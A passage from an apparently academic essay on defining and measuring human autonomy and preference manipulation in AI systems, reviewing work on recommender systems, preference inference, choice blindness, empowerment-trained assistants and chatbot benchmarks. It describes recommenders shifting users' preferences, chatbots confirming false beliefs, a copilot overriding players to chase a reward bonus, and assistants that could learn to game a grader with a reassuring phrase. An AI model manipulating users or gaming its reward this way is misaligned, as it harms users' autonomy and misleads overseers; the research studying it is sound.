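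In their illustration, a robot wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the robot can only get through by pushing him into the river. An ordinary robot pushes him in and collects 10. Farquhar and colleagues make the person's position delicate and score each action a by

U(a, Z(ā))

where Z is the delicate part of the situation, ā is a default action such as waiting, and Z(ā) is what the delicate part would have been after the default action. The robot therefore calculates its score as if the person were still on the path whatever it does. Pushing him gains nothing, so it takes the long way. If he falls in by accident, the robot does take the short way, because it responds to changes that it had no reason to cause.

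Bob's preferences are the delicate part. With inaction as the default, the system scores the videos by natural Bob's standards and gets −100 instead of 10. It therefore leaves him alone, without having to determine whether conspiracy theories are bad for him.

But the method gives the same result for Diana. The trainer scores its nudge by what Diana wants when she is tired, so it has no incentive to nudge her, whether with a truthful reminder or a lie. The method removes the incentive for both help and manipulation without distinguishing between them. This is sensible for a system that shouldn't change people, such as a news feed, but it defeats the purpose of a personal trainer or a therapist.

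A system can also change people when its objective doesn't reward doing so. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article, assuming that users become more interested in the topics they see. Their method reduced the change in users' preferences without any meaningful loss of accuracy, but the preferences still drifted. Even random recommendations caused some drift. In this simulation, a system that predicts well narrows users' tastes simply by showing them what they already like.

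The method is therefore safe only if unintended influence does little harm, a property Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They say that one bad example can disprove stability, that proving it seems hard, and that whether it holds is partly an empirical question. Carroll and colleagues take a broader view of influence, which includes side effects. The narrower view seems closer to the ordinary meaning of manipulation, since we don't usually say that a shop manipulated someone who developed a taste for its bread. But it may be too narrow for respect, because a company that knows its feed is narrowing people's tastes and does nothing about it is hardly excused by its software having no such aim.

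The method's score is also hard to measure by experiment, because it combines what happens after one action with the preferences that would have followed another, and no trial participant can experience both. Farquhar and colleagues report that, for effects over more than one step, experiments cannot in general determine the score. Researchers can calculate it in a simulation, or estimate it if they make further assumptions about causes. They also have to decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision.

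### Letting people judge the change itself

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that analysing causes will never be enough to tell help from manipulation, because people sometimes welcome a change that a system caused. Their example is a man who dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. If a recipe app gave him a taste for mushrooms, it would have changed his preferences, and he would be grateful.

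Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a person in their model can score what the system does but cannot directly score becoming someone else. They suggest adding such scores might better capture legitimate influence and personal autonomy. Suppose tired Diana still scores a nudge at −100 but scores becoming energised at 150. By her own standards, the nudge is now worth 50 and inaction 10, so the trainer should nudge her. Natural Bob might score becoming a conspiracy theorist at −150, which would lower the total for the videos to −250. Because the two cases now have different numbers, a rule could treat them differently.

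Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender system should explain how an item might change a user and ask permission before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about what a film contains. This is in effect one of the formal versions of self-endorsement, applied before the influence begins. They concede that a system might still manipulate people's preferences about their preferences, though they think these are more stable than ordinary ones.

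The larger model can also give different cases identical numbers. A lonely man might dread a sect's first meeting but long to become the cheerful believer it promises to make him, and his scores could match Diana's exactly. Someone who thinks the sect exploits him would have to add another fact to the model, perhaps about his loneliness or the sect's motives. Each addition separates some cases that the previous model scored the same, but no theorem shows when the list of facts is complete.

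### Combining several limits

Kanwal and Tran respond to this difficulty by imposing several limits at once, while the system otherwise tries to improve the person's well-being. They reject the aim of avoiding influence altogether, since they think that every system that people use for long will shape what they want. Besides the rule about factual errors, they propose that a system should:

- avoid setting a person's immediate wants against her longer-term commitments and values;
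- leave her able to endorse, at the end, what has happened;
- stay within a budget for how much, and how fast, it changes her preferences;
- keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

To apply the budget, an analyst measures at each step how far the person's expected preferences are from what they would have been under a baseline policy. No single distance may exceed δ, and their sum may not exceed the budget, B. Suppose the baseline is inaction and the distance between natural and influenced Bob is 1. If δ is below 1, the system may never turn him into a conspiracy theorist. If δ is at least 1 and B is 3, he may be one for up to three steps.

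With the same baseline, Diana's trainer may energise her for three steps or not at all, so the budget gives the same result for her as for Bob. Kanwal and Tran allow other baselines and suggest a human tutor for an educational system. If Diana's baseline is a human trainer who would also have nudged her, the distance is zero and the nudge passes. But the designer would probably choose that baseline because nudging already seemed acceptable in a trainer, so the formula would be applying a judgement about help and manipulation that somebody had already made.

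The endorsement requirement has a familiar fault because Kanwal and Tran apply it to the preferences the person has at the end, and by then the influenced Bob will happily endorse his videos. The other limits may catch what this one misses, so there is good reason to combine them. An assistant that strengthened Alice's craving with pictures of burgers would satisfy the rule about false beliefs, but it might exceed the budget or create a conflict between her craving and her diet plan.

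Kanwal and Tran leave open the baseline, the budget, the tolerances and the way to measure distance, and say that choosing them involves empirical assumptions and moral commitments. The July version of *Constructive Alignment* (2026) keeps the budget and still leaves the baseline dependent on cultural and developmental context. Surveys and experiments could help set some of these numbers. A designer would still have to argue that a tutor is the right comparison for a personal trainer but not for a video site.

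### Why more data would not separate Bob from Diana

Studying people instead of using formulas would not resolve Bob's case, because Carroll and colleagues already assume that the designer knows every reward function exactly and knows how each action would change the person. Real designers would have to estimate all of this. A perfect survey of Bob and Diana, repeated in each of their cognitive states, would produce the same table of scores for both, so it would not help researchers decide whom to leave alone.

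Supporters of human studies can reply that researchers would ask better questions, such as whether Diana knew that the trainer's message was false, whether she had agreed to nudges when she signed up, or how she feels about becoming someone who exercises. The answers would help, but a formula could include the same facts.

Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help friends whose wants are changing without any theory of which wants should count. A good friend would probably know whether to get Diana off the couch. But the friend would rely on what they had learned from years of knowing her, and most of that would not appear in a table of scores or a questionnaire.

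## Can preferences and endorsement be known from what people do and say?

Outside examples like Bob's and Diana's, designers have to work out what people want from what they do and say. Armstrong and Mindermann prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that nobody can work this out from behaviour alone, however much they observe. An observer also has to assume something about how people turn their wants into actions, and in Alice's case different assumptions lead to opposite conclusions.

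### Four explanations of the same orders

Suppose Alice orders salad whenever she orders a day ahead, and a burger whenever she orders while hungry. Tonight she is hungry. At least four explanations fit everything she does:

| Alice is | What she wants | How she chooses | What would serve her wants tonight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Salad when she plans ahead, a burger when she is hungry | Picks what she wants most | A burger |
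| Anti-rational | A burger when she plans ahead, salad when she is hungry | Picks what she wants least | Salad |
| Tempted | Always salad | Gives a burger too much weight when she is hungry | Salad |
| Guilty | Always a burger | Gives salad too much weight when she plans ahead | A burger |

Alice could place the same orders whether she is tempted by burgers or feels guilty about eating them. If she is tempted, a salad might be worth 3 to her and a burger 1, while hunger adds 4 to the burger's pull without making it worth more. She picks the salad when she orders ahead (3 against 1) and the burger when she is hungry (5 against 3). If she is guilty, a burger might be worth 3 and a salad 1, while planning ahead adds 4 to the salad's pull. She still picks the salad when she orders ahead (5 against 3) and the burger when she is hungry (3 against 1).

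Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her rationality, mistakes and biases. If π is the policy she actually follows, an explanation fits when

p(R) = π

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner makes this equation true. This holds because one possible planner returns π whatever R is. Alice could therefore want anything, even to starve, and still order exactly as she does.

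Watching Alice for longer would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation. An experimenter who made burgers free, or woke her at three in the morning, would learn nothing that the observer did not already know. Armstrong and Mindermann add, drawing on earlier work, that the possible harm is large. Whatever the assistant does for Alice, it cannot rule out that, judged by what she wants, it falls short at least half as badly as any system could.

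### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several explanations fit their data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all of Alice's choices has 1,000 lines. Any explanation that fits her choices also reproduces them when its planner is applied to its reward function, so it can't be much shorter than 1,000 lines. The rational explanation needs only a few lines more than the program. It gives each option 1 point if the program picks it and 0 otherwise, and has Alice choose the option with the most points. The anti-rational explanation makes the points negative and has her choose the option with the lowest score. A third short explanation is that she wants nothing and just follows the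 program. All three are about as simple as an explanation of her choices can be, and none of them helps an assistant work out whether the burger is a mistake.

The tempted explanation has to specify how strongly hunger affects Alice, for which foods and at what times. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that any sensible account of a person's biases contains a lot of such detail and is therefore longer. They leave this as a conjecture because nobody has formally defined "sensible". But they prove that reversing both the wants and the planner turns any explanation into its opposite and adds little more than two minus signs to its length. So even if the tempted explanation were the simplest, one in which Alice dreads salad and systematically pursues what she dreads would be nearly as simple.

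They consider several solutions. Someone could invent a programming language in which the right explanation is one character long, but would have to know that explanation first. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not help. Requiring the wants and the planner to be about equally complex excludes the three shortest explanations but probably admits others that are no more sensible.

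A better objection is that people infer each other's preferences every day. Alice's friends would probably agree about much of what she wants, and nobody would seriously suggest that she always picks what she likes least. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about what others tend to want and what counts as a mistake. The theorem therefore shows that a designer must supply assumptions that the data do not contain, not that Alice's wants are unknowable. It is easy to rule out the anti-rational Alice but much harder to choose between the tempted Alice and the guilty one, because reasonable people could defend either. That choice affects whether the assistant should place her order.

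Another suggestion is to examine how a person's brain produces her behaviour. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, a poker player with a strong hand stays in against an opponent who is betting very confidently. She may want the money and have judged from her cards that she will win. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that she will lose. If she were a computer program, we could check whether the code used the cards or his behaviour. But this works only if the labels in the code mean what they appear to mean, and a brain doesn't have such labels.

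### Why asking produces more behaviour to interpret

Asking Alice what she wants doesn't avoid the problem, because her answer is also behavior that needs explaining. If she says she wants to eat healthily, she could be the tempted Alice telling the truth or the guilty Alice saying what she thinks she ought to say.

Assuming that Alice means what she says, which is usually reasonable, doesn't settle much here, because she asked for one thing when she made her plan and another tonight. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite research in which the order of the questions changed how people described their values. In other research, some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the alternative. A designer who defers to Alice's account of her mistakes must still decide when and how to ask for it.

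Later methods have made the assumptions more flexible without removing them. *Inferring reward functions from demonstrators with unknown biases* is an anonymous conference submission that Armstrong and Mindermann call a promising first try. Its method starts by modeling a person as roughly rational but prone to random errors, then adjusts the planner to fit what she does. It can discover biases that nobody programmed into it, but it relies on her being fairly close to rational.

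Chatbot developers usually infer preferences from people's choices between pairs of answers, as Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, explains. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B as

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where a and b are the scores of the two answers. If people choose A three times in four, A must score about 1.1 points more than B. The model treats the fourth choice as random noise. When Wu trained a scoring model on 160,800 such comparisons, longer answers tended to score slightly higher, with a correlation of 0.16. People may want longer answers, or length may mislead them into thinking an answer is better. Both explanations fit the choices, and a million more comparisons of the same kind would only measure the tendency more precisely.

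Even the right explanation of Alice's wants would not provide a criterion of autonomy. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann propose that a system overrides a person's wants when it puts her in a situation where her own behaviour satisfies them poorly. This definition would cover an assistant that offers burgers to the tempted Alice when she is hungry, but it would also cover any system that fails to make her perfectly rational. They conclude that a robot that best served people's preferences would take control away from anyone irrational, and they acknowledge that their model does not yet capture self-determination.

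### Defending a choice one did not make

A criterion based on endorsement also requires facts about what Alice thinks of her own wants. Psychologists have found that people sometimes approve of a choice they never made.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. Each participant saw 15 pairs, and on three of them the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face, then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Counting everyone who later claimed to have noticed something, the figure was still no more than 26%. Even when the two faces looked quite different and people could take as long as they liked, they noticed no more than 27% of the swaps at the time.

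Participants explained these choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as the choices they had really made. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. A few described the face they had chosen, for instance praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn. The researchers call the effect choice blindness.

People may not care much which of two strangers' faces they prefer, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They asked 160 people in a park to rate, on a scale of 1 to 9, how much they agreed with 12 statements. Some people rated general principles and others rated current controversies, such as government surveillance of email. When a participant turned the page, a hidden patch of glue pulled away a slip of paper and exposed reversed versions of some statements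 beside the original ratings. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to read email now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked each participant to read aloud and explain three answers, two of which were reversed.

At least one reversal was accepted by 69% of participants, and three independent raters judged that 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. The accepted reversals moved people's ratings by an average of 4.4 points, so most of these participants' original ratings had not been near the middle of the scale. People with stronger views on a statement were more likely to notice a reversal, but participants still missed nearly a third of the reversals of ratings at either end of the scale. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no more likely to notice than anyone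 else.

One of the reversed principles was that protecting citizens' personal integrity matters more than promoting their welfare. People disagree about Alice's burger over much the same question. Participants noticed this reversal no more often than the other reversals.

### How many people really fail to notice

Later experiments have found the effect repeatedly, but its size varies widely. In *Self-delivered misinformation* (2017), participants corrected 61% of the altered answers, but 72% of participants missed at least one of three. In *Depolarizing American voters* (2020), voters corrected only 12% of altered answers in one experiment and 41% in another. The first experiment altered the answers with a magic trick on paper, and the second altered them on a computer. The difference may be because people expect computers to malfunction but don't expect a paper form to change, so they take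 the form as good evidence of what they think.

Wu tested the kind of judgement that developers use to train chatbots. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. For four of those pairs, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 objected to none. One participant had chosen an answer explaining how Lucifer came to be associated with the planet Venus. When the swap presented the other answer as their choice, the participant praised it for being specific and accurate, although it stated that Lucifer was a planet.

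But people who don't object to a swap may still have noticed it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran computerised versions of the experiment with 64 people and afterwards asked them to point out which pairs had been swapped. With colour photographs of varied scenes, participants identified 115 of the 138 swaps they had not reported at the time, and rarely picked a pair that had not been swapped. Their pupils also widened when the wrong picture appeared, even when they said nothing. Some participants thought they had pressed the wrong key. Most of those who never objected had assumed that the swaps were part of the experiment, and most of these people said they had made up reasons for the pictures they were shown.

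With faces, however, participants later identified only 20 of the 68 unreported swaps, perhaps because unfamiliar faces are hard to remember. Identifying a swap afterwards is only indirect evidence that someone noticed it at the time. Grassi and colleagues also did not use a magic trick, so their findings may not fully apply to the original experiments. Still, the findings give good reason to doubt that most people in these studies have no idea what they chose. Grassi and colleagues also cite a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate noticed about 85% of swaps, which suggests that people notice more swaps when they know the options and care about them.

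Alice knows burgers and cares about her diet, so she would probably notice if the assistant claimed she had never made a plan. She might not notice if its settings page showed that she had agreed to three reminders a day instead of two, or to messages in the evening instead of the morning. The method test from the third view depends on this kind of detail, because it judges an influence by whether she accepted it beforehand.

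The reason people stay silent makes little difference to a test that records only what they say. Wu points out that someone who notices a swap and lets it pass gives developers the same false information as someone who doesn't notice. But the difference matters a good deal for autonomy, since the person who notices still knows her own mind, and a researcher who asked her directly might find out what she thinks.

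### Whose values the true self reflects

If Alice's own answers are unreliable, someone else might try to judge which of her wishes are really her own. Readers of Frankfurt do this when they agree that the unwilling addict's craving is not his own. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that these judgements depend on the values of the person making them.

*Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (Lee and Feldman, 2025) repeated two of the three original studies with 803 Americans. In the first, participants read about people who had changed for the better, for the worse, or in a morally neutral way, such as by coming to prefer cats to dogs. They said whether each change came from the person's "true self", the deepest and most essential part of them, or from a "surface self" learned from others. On average, participants attributed 2.72 of four good changes to the true self, 2.14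 of four bad ones and 1.46 of four neutral ones. About 65% of those who read about someone overcoming alcoholism attributed the change to the true self, compared with 35% of those who read about the opposite change.

The second study used changes on which liberals and conservatives disagree. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how much each change showed the person's true self emerging.

| Participants | Changes towards liberal values | Changes towards conservative values |
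|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Both groups saw more of the true self in changes they would approve of. The original study found only a small political effect, and some of its statistics look weaker when Lee and Feldman recalculate them. The replication found a much larger effect, so it is the better evidence. *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self* extends the general finding to several cultures and to people with a low opinion of humanity. However, the replication's participants judged imaginary strangers and knew almost nothing about them except the change. They might rely less on their own values when judging a close friend.

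This makes the unwilling addict a less reliable guide than he seemed. Many readers disapprove of drug addiction, and that alone may lead them to see the craving as foreign to him. Someone who finds burgers disgusting may likewise see Alice's diet plan as what the real Alice wants. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) connects such beliefs to how people judge what someone values and whether she has shown weakness of will. An observer choosing between the tempted Alice and the guilty one makes this kind of judgement. The theorem shows that the observer must add an assumption, and these experiments suggest that people often take it from their own moral views.

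The public may not share philosophers' emphasis on endorsement either. Practical Ethics, a blog at the University of Oxford, discusses a man named Pierpont, whose homosexual desires conflict with what his church taught him. The philosopher Joshua Knobe reports that the most popular answer among the general public is that the desires show who he really is, even though he disapproves of them. Most philosophers give more weight to the values he endorses. A designer who chose a criterion by survey might therefore reject endorsement.

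### Building a criterion on unsteady answers

These results support the case for human studies, because no axiom implies that people will argue for an opinion they rejected a few minutes earlier. The ranking test, for example, assumes that Alice has a ranking of her preferences at a given time. A designer who relied on that assumption might have the assistant read her settings back to her and treat her agreement as confirmation, which is close to what the experimenters did with reversed answers.

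The same results make it harder to check a formula against people's reports. Suppose a formula implies that Alice does not endorse her craving, but Alice tells a researcher that she does. Her answer might reflect what she thinks, or what the question led her to believe she had already said. A defender of the formula could therefore reasonably keep it. But if the formula takes the same sort of answer as an input, the defender could not claim that it measures endorsement better than the interview does.

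Hall and colleagues consider counting an attitude as real only if the person notices when someone reverses their recorded answer. Under that rule, the assistant would rely on Alice's approval of daily reminders only if she objected to a record falsely showing that she had refused them. They are reluctant to adopt it because it would imply that about half of Swedes have no articulated views on the most prominent current moral issues. They also suggest that accepting a reversal can be a sign of flexibility. This is plausible for a complicated foreign conflict, where a thoughtful person might see the force of both sides, but it seems less plausible for a diet plan that Alice made for herself.

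Wu suggests asking people how confident they are, repeating comparisons to check for consistency, and having them state their criteria before they choose. These methods would probably give more consistent answers, and the photograph experiment suggests that direct questions can recover much of what people leave unsaid. But a thoroughly conditioned person may also answer consistently, and someone must decide how consistent the answers need to be. If Alice approves of evening reminders four times out of five, neither the theorem nor the experiments determine whether the assistant may send them.

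A record of Alice's choices that the assistant cannot edit would at least prevent it from claiming she approved things she didn't. The record would not show whether she still holds the views she recorded, or whether she was feeling tempted or guilty when she recorded them.

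## Do formal scores agree with people's own judgement?

People's reports of their own autonomy are unreliable, but researchers have few other ways to check a formula. If one assistant scores higher than another on a good measure of autonomy, someone who uses both should usually notice a difference. Two teams have come close to testing this with assistants trained to increase empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions can determine what happens next.

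### Assistants trained to empower people

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could override the player's commands but had no information about where the flags were. One version was rewarded only for how well the landings went, and the other was also rewarded for keeping the player's estimated empowerment high. After 25 practice rounds, each person played 50 rounds with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed.

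Players landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it. They also rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the table gives three of the averages. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the copilots were really the same, adjusted for the number of questions.

| Statement | With bonus | Without bonus | Probability |
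|---|---|---|---|
| The copilot made parts of the task easier | 6.4 | 5.55 | 0.007 |
| I had enough control over the lander | 4.7 | 3.6 | 0.175 |
| The copilot often overrode my useful commands | 4.5 | 5.35 | 0.371 |

The players clearly found the game easier with the bonus. They also reported more control, but with only 20 people this difference could easily be due to chance. Even with the better copilot, they leaned slightly towards agreeing that it often overrode useful commands.

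The bonus also had to be small. When Du and colleagues gave it too much weight, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, sometimes preventing a landing. A hovering craft earns a large bonus because it is stable and easy to steer in any direction, even though the player wants to land. The formula only approximated empowerment, which may partly explain the problem.

*Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024) later asked people about autonomy directly. Eight people played the same game with an ordinary copilot and with one that took over only when its own move looked better across all the goals the player might have. They rated the second copilot higher for ease, control and preserving their autonomy. These ratings are more relevant here than the earlier ones, but they still measure how players felt. The sample was also small, and players could win the game alone only 14% of the time.

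*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) tested a more realistic kind of help. Eighteen people worked on a programming problem for 25 minutes alone, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants that suggested code as they typed. One assistant was trained to empower the programmer, and stops its suggestions where the programmer has a decision to make. The other was the same language model without this training, with a limit on the length of its suggestions. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant came first.

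Fourteen of the 18 participants said they would enjoy using the empowering assistant more. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily have happened by chance. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other assistant, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. But the empowering assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person instead of 333, and each was about half as long. The study had no third assistant that made equally few and short suggestions for some other reason, so participants may simply have liked being interrupted less. Interrupting people less might be a kind of respect, but an assistant could also do that by using a timer to limit its suggestions.

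People also helped to set the method's free parameter, a probability cutoff. During training, a suggestion continues as long as a language model gives the whole suggestion a probability above the cutoff. Ellis and colleagues used a cutoff of about 80% with simulated programmers, but about 6% in the study with people, after participants in a pilot tended to prefer it. The mathematics gives a reason for an assistant to stop at an unpredictable point, but it doesn't determine how unpredictable the point must be before a programmer wants to take over.

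Both studies give some evidence that training on empowerment produces more useful assistants. They give weaker evidence that empowerment measures autonomy, because neither team calculated each participant's empowerment and compared it with her own account of how much control she had. Enjoyment is a poor substitute for such an account. Alice might enjoy an assistant that chose all her dinners and soothed her worries about them. A programmer might enjoy an assistant that left her less able to write code alone. The researchers would not have detected that loss of skill in this study, because participants worked alone only before using the assistants.

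### Scoring chatbots with simulated users

Other researchers score what a chatbot says instead of what a person can do. These scores are less formal than empowerment because a language model assigns them using written criteria. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues define agency as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately by acting in their environment, and test chatbots for six behaviours that they think support it. A language model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users for each behaviour. Another model scored the chatbots' replies, starting from ten points and deducting points for each fault it found from a list.

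The table describes the tests and gives the scores, as percentages, of two of the 25 chatbots in the main study.

| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | GPT-5 (Thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Wants advice but leaves out a crucial fact | 66.9 | 81.4 |
| Avoid value manipulation | Wants to act on an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, at some cost | 14.5 | 56.2 |
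| Correct misinformation | Sends a paragraph with one false statement in it | 50.5 | 85.3 |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the chatbot to make a major life decision | 58.1 | 44.0 |
| Encourage learning | Wants guidance towards an answer but not the answer | 48.3 | 32.8 |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 89.2 | 16.2 |
| Average | | 54.6 | 52.7 |

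The two chatbots have almost equal averages but behave very differently. The Claude model usually declines to act as a user's boyfriend but tends to talk people out of their unusual values, while the GPT model does nearly the reverse. Which model supports agency better depends on how much each behaviour matters, and the average weights all six behaviours equally. Sturgeon and colleagues discourage treating the scores as a ranking or as an objective measure of agency.

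Some of the criteria are also open to dispute. Suppose Alice tells an assistant that she is too stressed to decide whether to leave her job, and asks it to decide for her. The assistant loses points if it makes the decision. Someone who bases respect on consent could instead deduct points for refusing, since Alice delegated the decision. Sturgeon and colleagues consider it a strength that the test distinguishes supporting users' agency from agreeing with them. They may be right about a decision this important, but their judgement depends on a view about agency that no score could confirm.

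The researchers checked the judge against people in a study whose plan they registered in advance. In it, 468 online workers assessed 900 replies, with about five assessments per reply. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The judge's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, while the typical worker's agreement with the average of the other workers was 0.32. Language models from different companies agreed with each other much more closely, at 0.72 or above.

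The judge therefore predicts the average worker's opinion better than one more worker would, which is useful for anyone who wants to score thousands of replies cheaply. But the workers' instructions were as close as possible to the judge's, so the comparison mostly tests whether people and machines apply the same criteria in the same way. Both could consistently apply a mistaken criterion. The workers were also rating replies to imaginary users, so nobody in the study could say whether a reply had respected them.

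When Sturgeon and colleagues reviewed cases where the workers and the judge differed, they tended to side with the judge, perhaps because the workers had little time or knowledge of the subject. They say that people's assessments are not ground truth. This is reasonable, but it means that agreement with people supports the judge while disagreement hardly counts against it. It is also unclear what to make of the workers' disagreement with each other, since even careful workers might have different ideas of what agency requires, as philosophers do.

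A chatbot's score also depends on the instructions from the company that deploys it. In a further test of nine models from 2026, Sturgeon and colleagues ran each model once with an instruction to support the user's autonomy and once with an instruction to follow requests directly and efficiently. Every model scored higher with the first instruction, by 6.5 to 21.1 points. The average gap was 30 points on deferring important decisions.

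Newer measures can be checked much less thoroughly. *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* (2026) describes an emotional-support chatbot and automated scores for how well its replies support autonomy and avoid coercion and dependence. One person compared its replies with those of a simpler version on 24 examples and preferred it in 14. Choosing by coin toss would favour it at least that often more than a quarter of the time. The researchers call the result directional, not conclusive. They also ran the simpler version on ten real conversations, where its average score was 0.037, compared with 0.162 on invented ones. They take the positive score as a sign that the scoring works on real conversations, but they would need people's opinions of those replies to know whether the scores were correct.

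All these scores cover single replies or short exchanges. *Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls for measures of how much agency people retain over time. It describes an older person who misses a dose of medicine. She may have forgotten it or decided not to take it. A reminder helps if she forgot, but may be unwelcome pressure if she decided against the dose. A judge that saw only the reminder would have to give both cases the same score.

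### Ratings of real conversations

Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million Claude conversations with real users. They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. An assistant could disempower Alice in the first way by telling her that salt has no effect on blood pressure, in the second by pressing her to care less about her health, and in the third by writing a message to her sister that Alice would not stand behind.

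The researchers mostly counted conversations with the potential for such harm. A small model first discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, which left about 110,000. A larger model then rated each on a four-point scale, from none to severe, for three kinds of potential harm: the chatbot confirming dubious beliefs, users handing over moral judgements, and users handing over decisions or actions that involve their values. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe for at least one kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

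Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred. Users had apparently adopted false beliefs in about one conversation in 2,000, and had acted against their own values in about one in 5,500. These rates are probably underestimates, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never tell the chatbot.

To check the model's ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales. The model gave the same rating as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The second figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe". The check also compares the model only with an outside reader, as nobody asked the users whether they thought their judgements were still their own.

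Users left some evidence of what they thought by giving conversations a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations in which someone seemed to have adopted a false belief got better ratings than average, as did those with the potential for harm. But the ratings were much worse when someone seemed to have acted or judged against their own values.

Users' approval probably doesn't match their autonomy here because a person cannot object to a false belief while she still holds it. Most of the users who adopted one went on believing it. Some had become convinced that relatives or government agencies were conspiring against them, and they thanked the chatbot for opening their eyes. By contrast, users who sent messages that the chatbot had written for them sometimes regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". These users could compare what they had done with what they cared about. However,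 the researchers often took regret as the sign that an action didn't fit someone's values, so the low ratings in those cases partly result from how the researchers identified the cases.

Sharma and colleagues mention another possible explanation for the high ratings, which is that people may really want to defer. If Alice is tired of thinking about food and asks the assistant to plan every meal, the model may record that she has handed over decisions, but she may have good reasons. The researchers accept that deferring is not disempowering in itself. Whether it disempowers Alice depends on her values, which the transcript doesn't show. Ratings also cover whole conversations and come only from people who chose to give them, so they cannot show whether the same users would have preferred a reply that left more of the decision to them.

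Developers often train chatbots with a preference model, which predicts which replies people will like. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one such model would discourage disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts likely to elicit such replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen replies were disempowering about as often as the rest. But the model that graded the replies was unreliable. It sometimes passed one reply and failed another with identical advice because the first added a phrase such as "but you know best". An assistant trained on this grader might learn to add the phrase without changing anything else.

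### What privacy and fairness suggest

Researchers have already given formal definitions to two other values that once seemed too vague for mathematics. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and other computer scientists introduced in 2006, limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person. Let M be a procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two sets of data that differ only in one person's record. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

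P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

where ε (epsilon) is a number that someone has to choose. Smaller values give more protection.

Suppose researchers want to know how many people broke their diets last week. Each person secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she answers truthfully. If it lands tails, she tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. If Alice broke her diet, she says "yes" three times in four, and if she didn't, she says it one time in four. Either answer is therefore at most three times as likely in one case as in the other, so e^ε is 3 and ε is about 1.1. The guarantee holds whatever Alice is like and whatever else a snooper knows about her, and nobody has to run an experiment to confirm it.

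The theorem doesn't determine whether an ε of 1.1 is small enough. With ε at 0.1, Alice would say "yes" about 52% of the time if she broke her diet and 48% if she didn't. That hides what she did much better, but the researchers would need roughly a hundred times as many people for an equally precise estimate. People have to decide how much precision to give up for privacy, and a survey might help them. In the terms used for autonomy, differential privacy may need people for calibration but not to check that the guarantee holds.

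Some people also mean more by privacy than the definition covers. If a study finds that people who order takeaways at midnight have more heart attacks, Alice's insurer could use the finding against her even if she took no part in the study. Differential privacy permits this, but few people dispute that the protection it does give is valuable.

Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona (2022) point out in *The forgotten human autonomy in Machine Learning* that researchers have given non-discrimination several mathematical definitions that exclude one another. For example, a tool might be used to predict who will commit another crime in two groups of 100 people.

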